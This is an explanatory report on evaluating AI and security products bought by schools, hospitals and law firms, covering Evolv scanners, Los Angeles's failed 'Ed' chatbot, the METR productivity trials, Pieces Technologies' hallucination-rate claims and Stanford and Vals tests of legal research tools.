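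The same figures have other explanations, however. Neither percentage comes with a count, and a fall of 71% could be from seven incidents to two. Chance alone would split nine incidents at least that unevenly, in the same direction, about 9% of the time. Districts also tend to buy scanners after a bad year, and the next year is often more ordinary whatever they do. A school's records also include only the weapons that somebody found. If students bring as many knives as before, but the scanner misses them and staff who trust it search less, the records will show a fall.

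Staged tests would help to separate these explanations. If a district knew that its scanners caught nine knives in ten and the number of knives found still dropped by 72%, deterrence would be the most likely cause. If the scanners caught only one in two, the drop would be much harder to interpret. Deterrence can also weaken as students learn that the scanners miss knives. In Utica, three students carried knives past the scanners after the stabbing, when the whole district had reason to know that it was possible.

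Two of the satisfied districts had run tests. Lawrence Fernandez, who directs safety for the schools in Madera, California, said Evolv had been open about the scanner's limits but he did not take its word. He had law enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and found that small knives could pass on the lighter settings. Rio Rancho schools in New Mexico said their staff regularly test the equipment and that the results exceeded expectations. Neither district's account gives the number of passes or the settings. These tests are still much better evidence than a renewed contract, and other districts could copy the method instead of the purchase. Evolv says it encourages customers to test scanners independently.

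Fernandez's account also suggests that Evolv did not hide everything, and DalPorto too called the company "nothing but forthright". Some security directors evidently heard about the scanners' limits in private, while Utica's officials say they discovered them through their own investigation. What a district learned may have depended on whether anyone there knew what to ask.

### Evolv in 2026

Evolv has grown since the order. In August 2026 its customers included about 1,800 schools and 24 of the 100 largest US districts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). It had about 9,200 scanners in use across all its markets, usually under four-year contracts, and some customers were signing new contracts to get a second-generation Express. Evolv (2026) announced in February that the schools in East Baton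 Rouge, Louisiana, had extended the system to twelve high schools, a year after their first purchase.

Evolv has softened its claims. After the stabbing in Utica, it changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones". It also sells an X-ray machine, eXpedite, that screens bags automatically, and 70% of new eXpedite buyers took Express as well. Screening bags separately is a sensible answer to false alarms from laptops, but it requires students to hand over their bags, which Evolv once advertised as unnecessary.

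Schools react to errors they can see. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School switched off an AI weapons detector from a different company, CurvePoint, in November 2026 because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Evolv's online portal for schools shows administrators the alert rates at each entrance so that they can adjust staffing and sensitivity, but it can't show them the weapons the scanners missed.

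## Los Angeles schools' chatbot and the pull of a demonstration

In mid-2023, the board of the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the US, approved a contract for a chatbot called Ed that nobody had built yet. The district could not test Ed first, whereas a school considering a weapons scanner can carry a knife through it. The contract, worth up to $6.2 million over five years, went to AllHere, a small Boston company whose main product sent text messages to the families of children who missed school.

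Ed would appear as a smiling sun. AllHere was to connect it to the district's records of grades, attendance, test results and special education, so that it could tell parents how their child was doing in maths and show each student what to work on next. Alberto Carvalho, the district's superintendent, called it a "personal assistant" for students.

### Launch and collapse

Carvalho launched Ed on 20 March 2024 in a school gym with balloon arches and a DJ. Someone in a sun costume posed with the dignitaries, and students at a table typed in questions. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) describes the answers as boilerplate but potentially helpful. LAist's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* reports that Carvalho told the audience, "We know it will succeed."

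Education Week (2024) reported that about 1,000 students had been testing Ed since January. Carvalho said that 55,000 students at selected schools would now have it and that the rest would follow, perhaps within weeks. Only a few schools ended up trying it, each with a sample of students and parents, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*.

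On 14 June AllHere furloughed most of its staff. The district switched the chatbot off the same day, because the company had supplied the people who supervised it. The district had paid about $3 million by then. Tony Aguilar, a district official, said the chatbot answered only questions it recognised and might reply to others with "Ask your teacher". A spokesperson refused to say how well it had performed or how many people had used it.

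The district maintains that it got what it paid for. It kept the web portal that the chatbot was part of, owned the software under the contract, and stopped payment on an outstanding invoice when AllHere collapsed. These terms limited its spending to about half the contract's value. But a portal that opens several systems with one sign-in is much more ordinary than the assistant Carvalho had described, and without usage figures nobody outside the district can judge whether it was worth $3 million.

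### Charges, searches and a missing report

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in mid-August 2024, according to Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says*, though other reports give September. That November, federal prosecutors charged its founder and former chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that in 2021 she told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. She also allegedly named the school systems of New York City and Atlanta as customers, though neither had a contract. Prosecutors say she obtained nearly $10 million from investors.

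Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty. According to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026), the court postponed hearings three times in 2025 so that the two sides could discuss a resolution, and as of March 2026 the file had shown no activity since September. The charges concern what she told investors, and it is not public whether she told the district the same things.

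The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office on 25 February 2026. *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) cites law enforcement sources who said the investigation concerns, at least in part, his dealings with a subcontractor that brought the chatbot to the district. Agents also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, an education sales consultant and longtime associate of Carvalho. Kerr says AllHere owes her a $630,000 commission on the deal.

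Keierleber and Moore obtained a calendar invitation from Kerr for a meeting about AllHere at district headquarters in January 2023, five months before the vote, but could not confirm that the meeting took place. Carvalho says he had no part in choosing AllHere, which won a competitive tender. He resigned on 21 June 2026. Prosecutors had not charged him or Kerr by then, and he denies any wrongdoing.

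In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force to examine what went wrong, and he expected it to finish in about three months. As of March 2026 it had made no public announcement, according to Fortune (2026). The district's inspector general also opened an inquiry (Keierleber, 2024, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*), but that office's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention AllHere. The 74, an education news site, asked for the bids and the district's assessment of them in September 2024 and was still waiting 18 months later.

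The public therefore does not know why the district preferred AllHere to the other two bidders, Afirma and Kokomo 24/7. If the panel that scored the bids misjudged them, better evidence might have changed the choice. If personal connections decided it, better evidence would have helped only if unfavorable findings could have blocked the purchase.

### What the district could have checked

A vendor's claims about its customers are the easiest to check. If AllHere's bid named New York and Atlanta, two phone calls would have exposed the problem. AllHere did have one large customer, Miami-Dade, the Florida district that Carvalho had led until early 2022. The district awarded it a $1.89 million contract that October, but could have vouched only for a few months of text messaging. AllHere later abandoned that contract as well, after collecting about $1.6 million, according to the Miami Herald.

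AllHere's finances would have been harder to check. The district says it saw no red flags, and simply requesting the accounts might not have revealed any. According to prosecutors, Smith-Griffin created a fake email account for the company's outside financial consultant and used it to send false documents to her largest investor. *The key investors who once touted L.A. Schools' failed $6M AI chatbot* (Keierleber, 2024) quotes Betty Francisco, whose firm was a minor investor, as saying she had understood AllHere to be "doing really well" shortly before it collapsed. A buyer can require independently audited accounts in its tender and confirm them directly with the auditor.

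The district could also have planned for its supplier to fail. AllHere's bankruptcy petition listed $2.9 million in assets, and Government Technology reports that the Los Angeles contract was valued at $2.88 million. A company with almost no assets beyond one customer's contract has no reserves to draw on when the work runs late.

The district had to commission its chatbot because nothing suitable existed off the shelf. It therefore had no finished product to test, as its spokesperson pointed out in LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. It could still have asked whether AllHere had done this kind of work before. The hard part was gathering student data from many separate computer systems, and Feldstein, an expert quoted in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), saw no evidence that AllHere had experience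 with that. He guessed that the job as announced could cost ten times what the company was being paid.

The low price was a warning sign. Carvalho spoke of giving 540,000 students a school of their own through "absolute personalization", but $6.2 million over five years comes to about $2.30 per student a year. Experts interviewed for *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) said that education tools often work best on narrow problems, and that districts should be wary of a company whose AI can supposedly do everything. Los Angeles could have started with a prototype that answered one kind of question from one set of records, and decided on the rest after seeing it work.

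The district could have examined the chatbot's data handling before the launch, but only once AllHere had built part of the system. Chris Whiteley, a senior engineering director whom AllHere laid off in April 2024, warned the district about the data handling. He said the chatbot put students' personal information into every prompt it sent to the underlying language model, even when the question had nothing to do with that information. The word "Hello" alone brought up a student's grades and progress towards graduation. He also said seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, which a district official later agreed would breach the contract.

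Whiteley says nobody at the district replied to him. According to Carvalho, AllHere denied the allegations. "The product worked, right, but it worked by cheating," Whiteley told Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*. Nobody watching the answers appear on the screen could have known whether he was right, but a technician with access to the chatbot's outgoing messages could probably have settled the matter in an afternoon.

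### What Los Angeles went by

The district says it chose AllHere because the company was "most aligned" with its vision and was an established name in educational technology. After the collapse, a senior official argued that others had been fooled too, and pointed to favourable press coverage.

AllHere's investors helped generate some of that coverage. Rethink Education, an early investor, said it had helped Smith-Griffin get a featured place on the Forbes 30 Under 30 list for education in 2021, and that the profile then attracted other investors. Rethink also recruited a former head of Chicago's public schools to AllHere's board. An investment group's case study credits her and another director with helping the company win contracts from large districts.

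One investor was involved in the magazine profile, the backing from well-known investors and the respected board that a buyer would have seen in 2023. The buyer could easily have counted these as three separate endorsements. As with the hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model, a long list of supporters is weak evidence if most of them relied on each other.

The launch came about nine months after the board's vote, so it cannot have persuaded the district to buy. Its audience was parents, reporters and other school systems. By then, Los Angeles also planned to market the product to other districts and share the profits with AllHere. Carvalho and Smith-Griffin presented Ed together at an education technology conference in San Diego in April. Another superintendent in the room might have taken Carvalho for a satisfied customer, although his district stood to earn money from the product and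 few of its students had used it.

Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that a recommendation from someone a district trusts does not replace the district's own checks.

### Why a few good answers persuade

A parent at the students' table might have seen Ed give a sensible reply about a reading assignment. She would probably have expected it to answer a question about a maths test too, since a person who can answer one can usually answer the other.

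Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples of how people, after seeing what a model gets right or wrong, judge where else it might succeed. The examples covered 79 tasks from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. A language-processing program could predict these judgements, so people generalise from a model's answers in consistent ways.

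The researchers then checked whether language models are good at the things people would expect, judging by their other answers, and found that they often are not. More capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

A better model can give worse results if people trust it too much. Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer is worth $1 to the user and a wrong one costs $20, so relying on the model pays only when it is more than about 95% likely to be right. The weaker model makes silly mistakes, so people trust it with only 50 easy questions. It gets 49 right, for a gain of $29. The stronger model answers some hard exam questions well, so people trust it with 400 questions. It gets 360 right and 40 wrong, and they lose $440. If a wrong answer cost only $1, the stronger model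 would be the better choice, with a gain of $320 against $48.

The models in that study are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. Benchmark questions also differ from the ones parents ask a school. But better models do not remove the problem for a product like Ed, which combined another company's language model with the district's own records. Whiteley's source code showed that the text came through a Microsoft service that uses ChatGPT. That model could write a friendly paragraph about almost any child, but whether the paragraph was true depended on AllHere's connections to the records. An audience could not see those connections or judge them from the quality of the writing.

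### Programmers who felt faster

Ed had a pilot, which gives users weeks with a product instead of the minutes they get in a demonstration. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology at George Washington University, advises schools to test any new tool with a small group and ask the users what they think before a wider launch. Their answers will show whether they like the tool and can use it, but are much weaker evidence that it saves time or improves results.

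*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial comparing what users believed with what happened. The researchers ran it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on established software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could use AI, programmers mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

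The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, it had increased their time by 19%. Although they were experts judging their own work, they had to rely on their impressions because they couldn't compare how long the same task would take with and without AI.

The tools have improved a great deal since the original trial, and the slowdown it measured no longer applies to them. The table shows METR's further figures beside those from the trial.

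| METR's evidence | What users reported | Measured time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with early-2025 tools | 20% less time | 19% more |
| Later study, programmers from the first trial | – | 18% less (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| Later study, new recruits | – | 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, published May 2026 | Three times as fast (median) | Not measured |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, and both include the possibility of no gain. But METR (2026) thinks the late-2025 tools probably sped programmers up by more than these figures suggest. Some programmers kept the work they expected AI to speed up most out of the study, so the measured tasks were unrepresentative. METR also notes in a progress report that many programmers now run several AI agents at once on different tasks, so the time taken on any one task is a less useful measure than it was.

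Epoch AI, a research institute, found signs of improvement without relying on programmers' impressions. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that the models estimated would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours.

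The survey respondents may therefore be right that they are faster, but their answers are a poor guide to how much faster. They estimated that the value of their work had increased 1.4 to 2 times, well below the threefold increase in speed. METR has some doubts about the size of even these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group it looked at, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

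The same caution applies to the Canadian clinicians who reported saving time with AI scribes, and it would have applied to the 1,000 students who tried Ed. A student can say whether the chatbot was friendly, but not whether it improved her reading. A school or clinic can better test a tool's effect by copying METR's design on a small scale. Staff would toss a coin for each task, or each week, to decide whether to use the tool, and record how long the work takes. As METR's experience shows, this gets harder once people like a tool too much to give it up temporarily.

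### When a demonstration is worth watching

Demonstrations still have some value. For the US cities that had to sign a contract before they could use a product, a demonstration was the best look they could get beforehand. Demonstrations also make decision-makers notice what they are buying. San Diego's school board approved an AI tool that suggests grades for students' writing as part of a broader contract, which it passed without discussion in a single vote with more than 70 other items. Two members later said they had not known about the tool.

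How much a buyer learns from a demonstration depends mainly on who chooses the questions. Suppose a school chatbot answers ten questions in front of the buyer. If the vendor picked and rehearsed all ten, a good chatbot and a bad one will both get them right, so the buyer can't tell which it has. If the buyer instead brings a random selection of questions parents have asked, a good chatbot will do much better than a bad one.

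| Share of parents' questions the chatbot gets right | Chance that it gets all ten right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 60% | 0.6% |

A chatbot that is right 95% of the time is about 100 times as likely to answer ten questions in a row correctly as one that is right 60% of the time. A 99% chatbot is only 1.5 times as likely to do so as a 95% one. Like Ontario's two recordings, an unscripted demonstration can expose a bad product but cannot show that a decent one is safe. Ed sent users back to their teachers when it did not recognise a question, and ten parents asking their own questions would probably have found that out quickly.

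A district can test the product of every bidder that has one to show by loading records for 20 invented students, with grades, absences and a few deliberate gaps. Vendors can fairly object that their product needs the buyer's data to work, but no district should hand over real student records before there is a contract. If the product does not exist yet, as in Los Angeles, the district can run the same test on the first prototype.

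A demonstration is most informative under these conditions:

- The people who will use the system supply the questions, in their own words and languages. Carvalho had promised that Ed would talk to families in 100 languages.
- The vendor sees the questions for the first time in the room, and one of the buyer's staff does the typing. Ontario's scribe vendors worked unobserved.
- Some questions have no answer in the records, and some should go to a human, such as a message from a student who is in danger.
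- Someone has written down the right answers beforehand and counts every miss, including replies that only send the user elsewhere.
- The buyer repeats some questions in different words, because a language model may give different answers.
- Every bidder gets the same questions under the same rules.
- A technician watches what data the system sends out, and where it goes.

The last condition would have addressed Whiteley's complaint, which good answers alone could not have done. Even a demonstration that met all seven conditions would not show whether a chatbot improves attendance or reading. Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, a professor at the University of Southern California, said there was no evidence that Ed could produce the academic recovery the district hoped for. To get such evidence, the district would have had to compare students who had the chatbot with similar students who did not, over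 at least a few months.

After the demonstration, a buyer can write the questions into the contract as an acceptance test that the product must pass before payment. Stephen Aguilar, who studies AI in education at the same university, points out that different versions of a model can produce different results, so a buyer should keep evaluating the product. A district can save its questions and its 20 invented students and use them to test the product again after every update.

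## Claimed hallucination rates in hospital and legal software

Los Angeles bought its chatbot without any figure for how often it would be wrong. Companies that sell AI for medical notes and legal research do quote such figures. Pieces Technologies told Texas hospitals that its software had a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the US, told law firms that their AI tools avoided hallucinations or gave hallucination-free citations.

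### The figure Pieces advertised

Pieces, a Dallas company, sells AI that reads hospital patients' electronic records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment for staff. The Texas Attorney General's Office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company their patients' data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, and that health systems were among the company's backers. A hospital reassured by Pieces' customer list would have needed to know which customers were also investors.

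The company advertised that its product drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the law firm Kelley Drye's account of the case. Staff who take that literally will check the notes less, so the error rate matters more.

Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised two figures: under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations, and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These rates are equal, so a hospital could not tell whether critical and severe errors were different things. The second figure also lacks a unit, and could refer to summaries, sentences or single facts. Published accounts of the case explain little about how Pieces defined "critical" or "severe", who looked for the errors or how many summaries they checked.

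### How many notes it would take

Suppose Pieces meant one summary in 100,000. Reviewers could test this by comparing summaries with patients' charts and counting the severe errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* summaries contain no severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is very close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

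The table applies the rule to the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces had produced.

| Summaries checked, with no severe error found | Highest rate still plausible | Severe errors possible in 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 162,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 16,200 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1,620 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 162 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 54 |

To support its claim, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. One severe error would raise the number of summaries needed to about 474,000, and two would raise it to about 630,000.

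Doctors' experience could not have confirmed the figure either. A doctor who reads 20 summaries a day, 220 days a year, would take almost 23 years to read 100,000. If the true rate were 100 times what Pieces claimed, the same doctor would read a summary with a severe error about once every ten working weeks, and might not notice the error.

Refuting such a claim takes much less work than confirming it. If the rate really is 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checks 300 summaries has only a 0.3% chance of finding a severe error, so finding even one would be strong evidence against the vendor's claim. If 1% of the summaries contain severe errors, the hospital has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The check would take about 25 hours.

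### What counts as severe, and who decides

A vendor can lower its severe error rate by defining "severe" more narrowly, without improving its software. In the invented example below, 2,000 of 100,000 summaries contain a false or misleading statement, and a reasonable company might use any of the definitions shown.

| What the company counts | Summaries | Advertised rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any false or misleading statement | 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
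| A false statement about a drug, diagnosis or test result | 200 | 1 in 500 |
| A false statement that could harm the patient if nobody noticed | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| A false statement that could harm the patient and that no clinician corrected | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

The last definition also credits the software with the clinicians' work. Pieces's agreement with Texas defines a hallucination as an "incorrect or misleading" output, which matches the first row.

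The unit of measurement matters as much as the definition of a hallucination. If each summary contains 30 statements, and one summary in 500 has a single serious falsehood, the vendor can truthfully advertise a rate of 1 in 15,000 statements. A hallucination rate may also leave out omissions, since they aren't made-up facts, though they were the most common failing in Ontario's test of AI note-takers.

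The measured rate also depends on how errors are found. Few companies would pay clinicians to read 300,000 summaries, so the obvious method is to have them review only the ones that software flags as suspicious. If the software catches half of the severe errors, the measured rate will be half the true one, and the company will need 600,000 clean summaries instead of 300,000 to support the same claim. The company could estimate the share the software catches by planting severe errors in a few hundred summaries and counting how many it flags. A buyer who asks for that share will learn more from it than from the headline rate.

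Human checkers also disagree with each other. In the tests of legal AI described below, two lawyers grading the same answers separately typically disagreed about one item in six or seven. Clinicians may agree more often about whether an error is severe, but they would have to agree almost perfectly to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000.

### What Texas required

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). His office had investigated the company's accuracy figures under the state's deceptive trade practices law and concluded that they were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. It did not find that the figures were definitely false, and because the two sides settled,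 no court tested the evidence.

Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise about its future conduct. It must explain clearly and prominently what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to back up the figures, as Fox also reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* adds that the company must make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its software.

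The agreement imposed no financial penalty. It runs for five years, though the attorney general's office can end it after one if the company asks. But under Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, a breach of such an assurance is initial proof that the company broke the state's law on deceptive practices. The state can reopen the matter at any time, and a hospital keeps its own right to sue.

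Pieces denies wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "has accurately set forth its hallucination rate", that the agreement covered only that rate, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The company and the attorney general may both be partly right, because a severe hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000 could be arithmetically correct under a narrow enough definition of "severe" and still mislead a hospital that took the word in its ordinary sense.

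The duty to disclose was therefore a sensible remedy, because a hospital that knows the definition, the number of summaries checked and the method of checking can judge how far to trust the figure. But a company can meet the duty by explaining a weak method, without running a better test. An auditor confirming the rate from scratch would also have to check 300,000 summaries, which gives a company good reason to choose disclosure.

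### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Legal research software has to find the statutes and court decisions that govern a question, and a lawyer who relies on a wrong answer may lose the case or face sanctions. In 2023 the main vendors began adding AI that answers questions in plain English, and promised it would not invent things as ChatGPT did. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its product "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

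In that method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, the software searches a legal database for documents related to the question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. A model that can read a court's decision should describe it better than one relying on what it learned in training. The software can still retrieve the wrong documents, or the model can misread the right ones.

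*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic outside test of these claims, which the vendors had published without supporting evidence. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers, and 70 concerned law that varies by jurisdiction or had recently changed. Another 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

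They preregistered the questions, meaning they filed them publicly before running the test, so they could not keep only the ones the products answered badly. They pasted each question into each product by hand and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person, working only from the written grading instructions, agreed with the first three graders on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to reply or gave no sources for its key claims.

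| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have about the same hallucination rate by the usual measure, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low because it didn't fully answer most of the questions. The last column, calculated from the other figures, leaves out incomplete answers, and by that measure Ask Practical Law AI does slightly worse than Westlaw's product. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error. Measuring errors per statement would narrow the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI.

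All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, so the vendors were right that retrieval helps. But even Lexis+ AI, the best of the three, hallucinated in about one in six answers.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and do not claim that lawyers encounter errors at these rates in daily work. Only the vendors know what lawyers usually ask. With about 200 questions, each figure has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. A firm can't use the results to predict how often its own lawyers will get a bad answer, but they are ample evidence against any claim that these tools never hallucinate.

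### A real case that doesn't support the claim

LexisNexis could defend its slogan as literally true, because the claim about "linked legal citations" holds as long as each link leads to a real document. The Stanford researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It named a real case, but a different judge wrote the opinion. The researchers point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be hallucination-free in this sense.

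The Westlaw product made other kinds of mistakes. It stated the opposite of one Supreme Court decision, and it said that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. It also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that Westlaw's software removes citations to overruled cases after the model has written the answer, which would hide the source when the lawyer most needs to check it.

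Thomson Reuters executives used "hallucination" in different senses. One seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. As with "severe" in the Pieces case, the claimed rate depends on how the vendor defines the word, so a law firm comparing two vendors' claims might be comparing rates of different kinds of error.

LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the test, so the results do not cover it. The company said at the time that "our promise is not perfection" but that all linked citations were hallucination-free. This is a more honest version of the same claim, because a careful reader can now see that it is about the links and not the answers.

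### Who gets to test

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from the Stanford team for access to AI-Assisted Research, its main product, which only law firms could use at the time. The researchers first published results for Ask Practical Law AI. That tool searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers, so it left many questions without a full answer and was a poor substitute for a product that searches all of Westlaw's cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters granted access after those results came out. When the researchers tested AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024, it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

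A law firm considering AI-Assisted Research before then had no outside evidence about it, and the company selling it had decided who could produce any. The firm could have tested the product itself during a trial. A tool that hallucinated 17% of the time on questions as hard as Stanford's would have had less than a 1% chance of answering 30 of them without a hallucination. Reading the cited cases would have taken the most time.

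Restrictions on access also limit the size of a test. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit using a program to send questions, so the Stanford team had to enter each one by hand, which is one reason it asked only about 200. Researchers can use programs to question general models, and *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 of them on 413 questions each, or 5,369 runs in all. Outsiders can therefore learn more about general models than about the specialist products law firms buy.

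### The vendors that stayed away

Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems, has tried to compare legal products in cooperation with their makers. Its first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists results for four products, from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow. Vals also evaluated Lexis+ AI, but LexisNexis withdrew it from the tasks in the report.

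The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research and appeared that October. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 questions with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. The specialist products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Lawyers who answered the same questions without AI scored 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

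The lawyers' score may understate their work, because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for, and fewer of their answers were worthless. A firm should still compare a tool's error rate with that of its own lawyers, not with zero.

None of the market leaders appeared in the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and gave LawSites no reason. vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for AI tools aimed at large organisations. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken the test but did not want its results made public.

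Vals's terms let any vendor withdraw a product before publication. Fewer vendors would probably take part without that right, but it means the published scores cover only products whose makers chose not to withdraw them. Suppose six products would score 80%, 78%, 76%, 65%, 60% and 55%, and the makers of the bottom three withdraw. The published average would be 78%, while the average for all six would be 69%. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

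If vendors with good products gain from publishing test results and vendors with bad ones lose, a vendor's absence from a test suggests that it expected to do badly. But a market leader has less to gain, because firms already buy its product, so it might stay away even if it expected to do well. The absence of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters is therefore weak evidence about their accuracy and better evidence that their customers were not insisting on a test.

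### Tests without the vendors' consent

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, another Stanford team (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the absent companies' tools for comparing the law in all 50 states. LexisNexis said its tool did in minutes what had taken weeks, and Westlaw promised "current and thorough findings". The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions on state unemployment insurance law, based on a table that US Labor Department lawyers spend six months compiling.

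Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, where random guessing would get 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes to almost everything, so it found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its yes answers were wrong and a lawyer would have to weed them out. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its yes answers but found only 29% of the laws, so a lawyer relying on it would miss most of them.

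When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it gave a different answer to 12 of 24 questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it, which may have lowered its score.

The researchers also tested their own tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes, many were errors in the answer key. In 135 cases, the government's lawyers had missed a law that STARA had found. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%. The team did not check the commercial tools' mistakes in the same way, so the 92% is not comparable with those tools' scores of 58% and 64%. In the three topics where the team checked all the systems, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were correct, so most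 of the commercial tools' apparent errors were probably real.

*Legal Research Bench*, from Vals, tests general models released between February and June 2026, which could search the web and a database of court opinions. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and listed the points that a correct answer to each must include, about nine on average. Another AI model marked the answers. In an earlier trial, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87% of points, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another.

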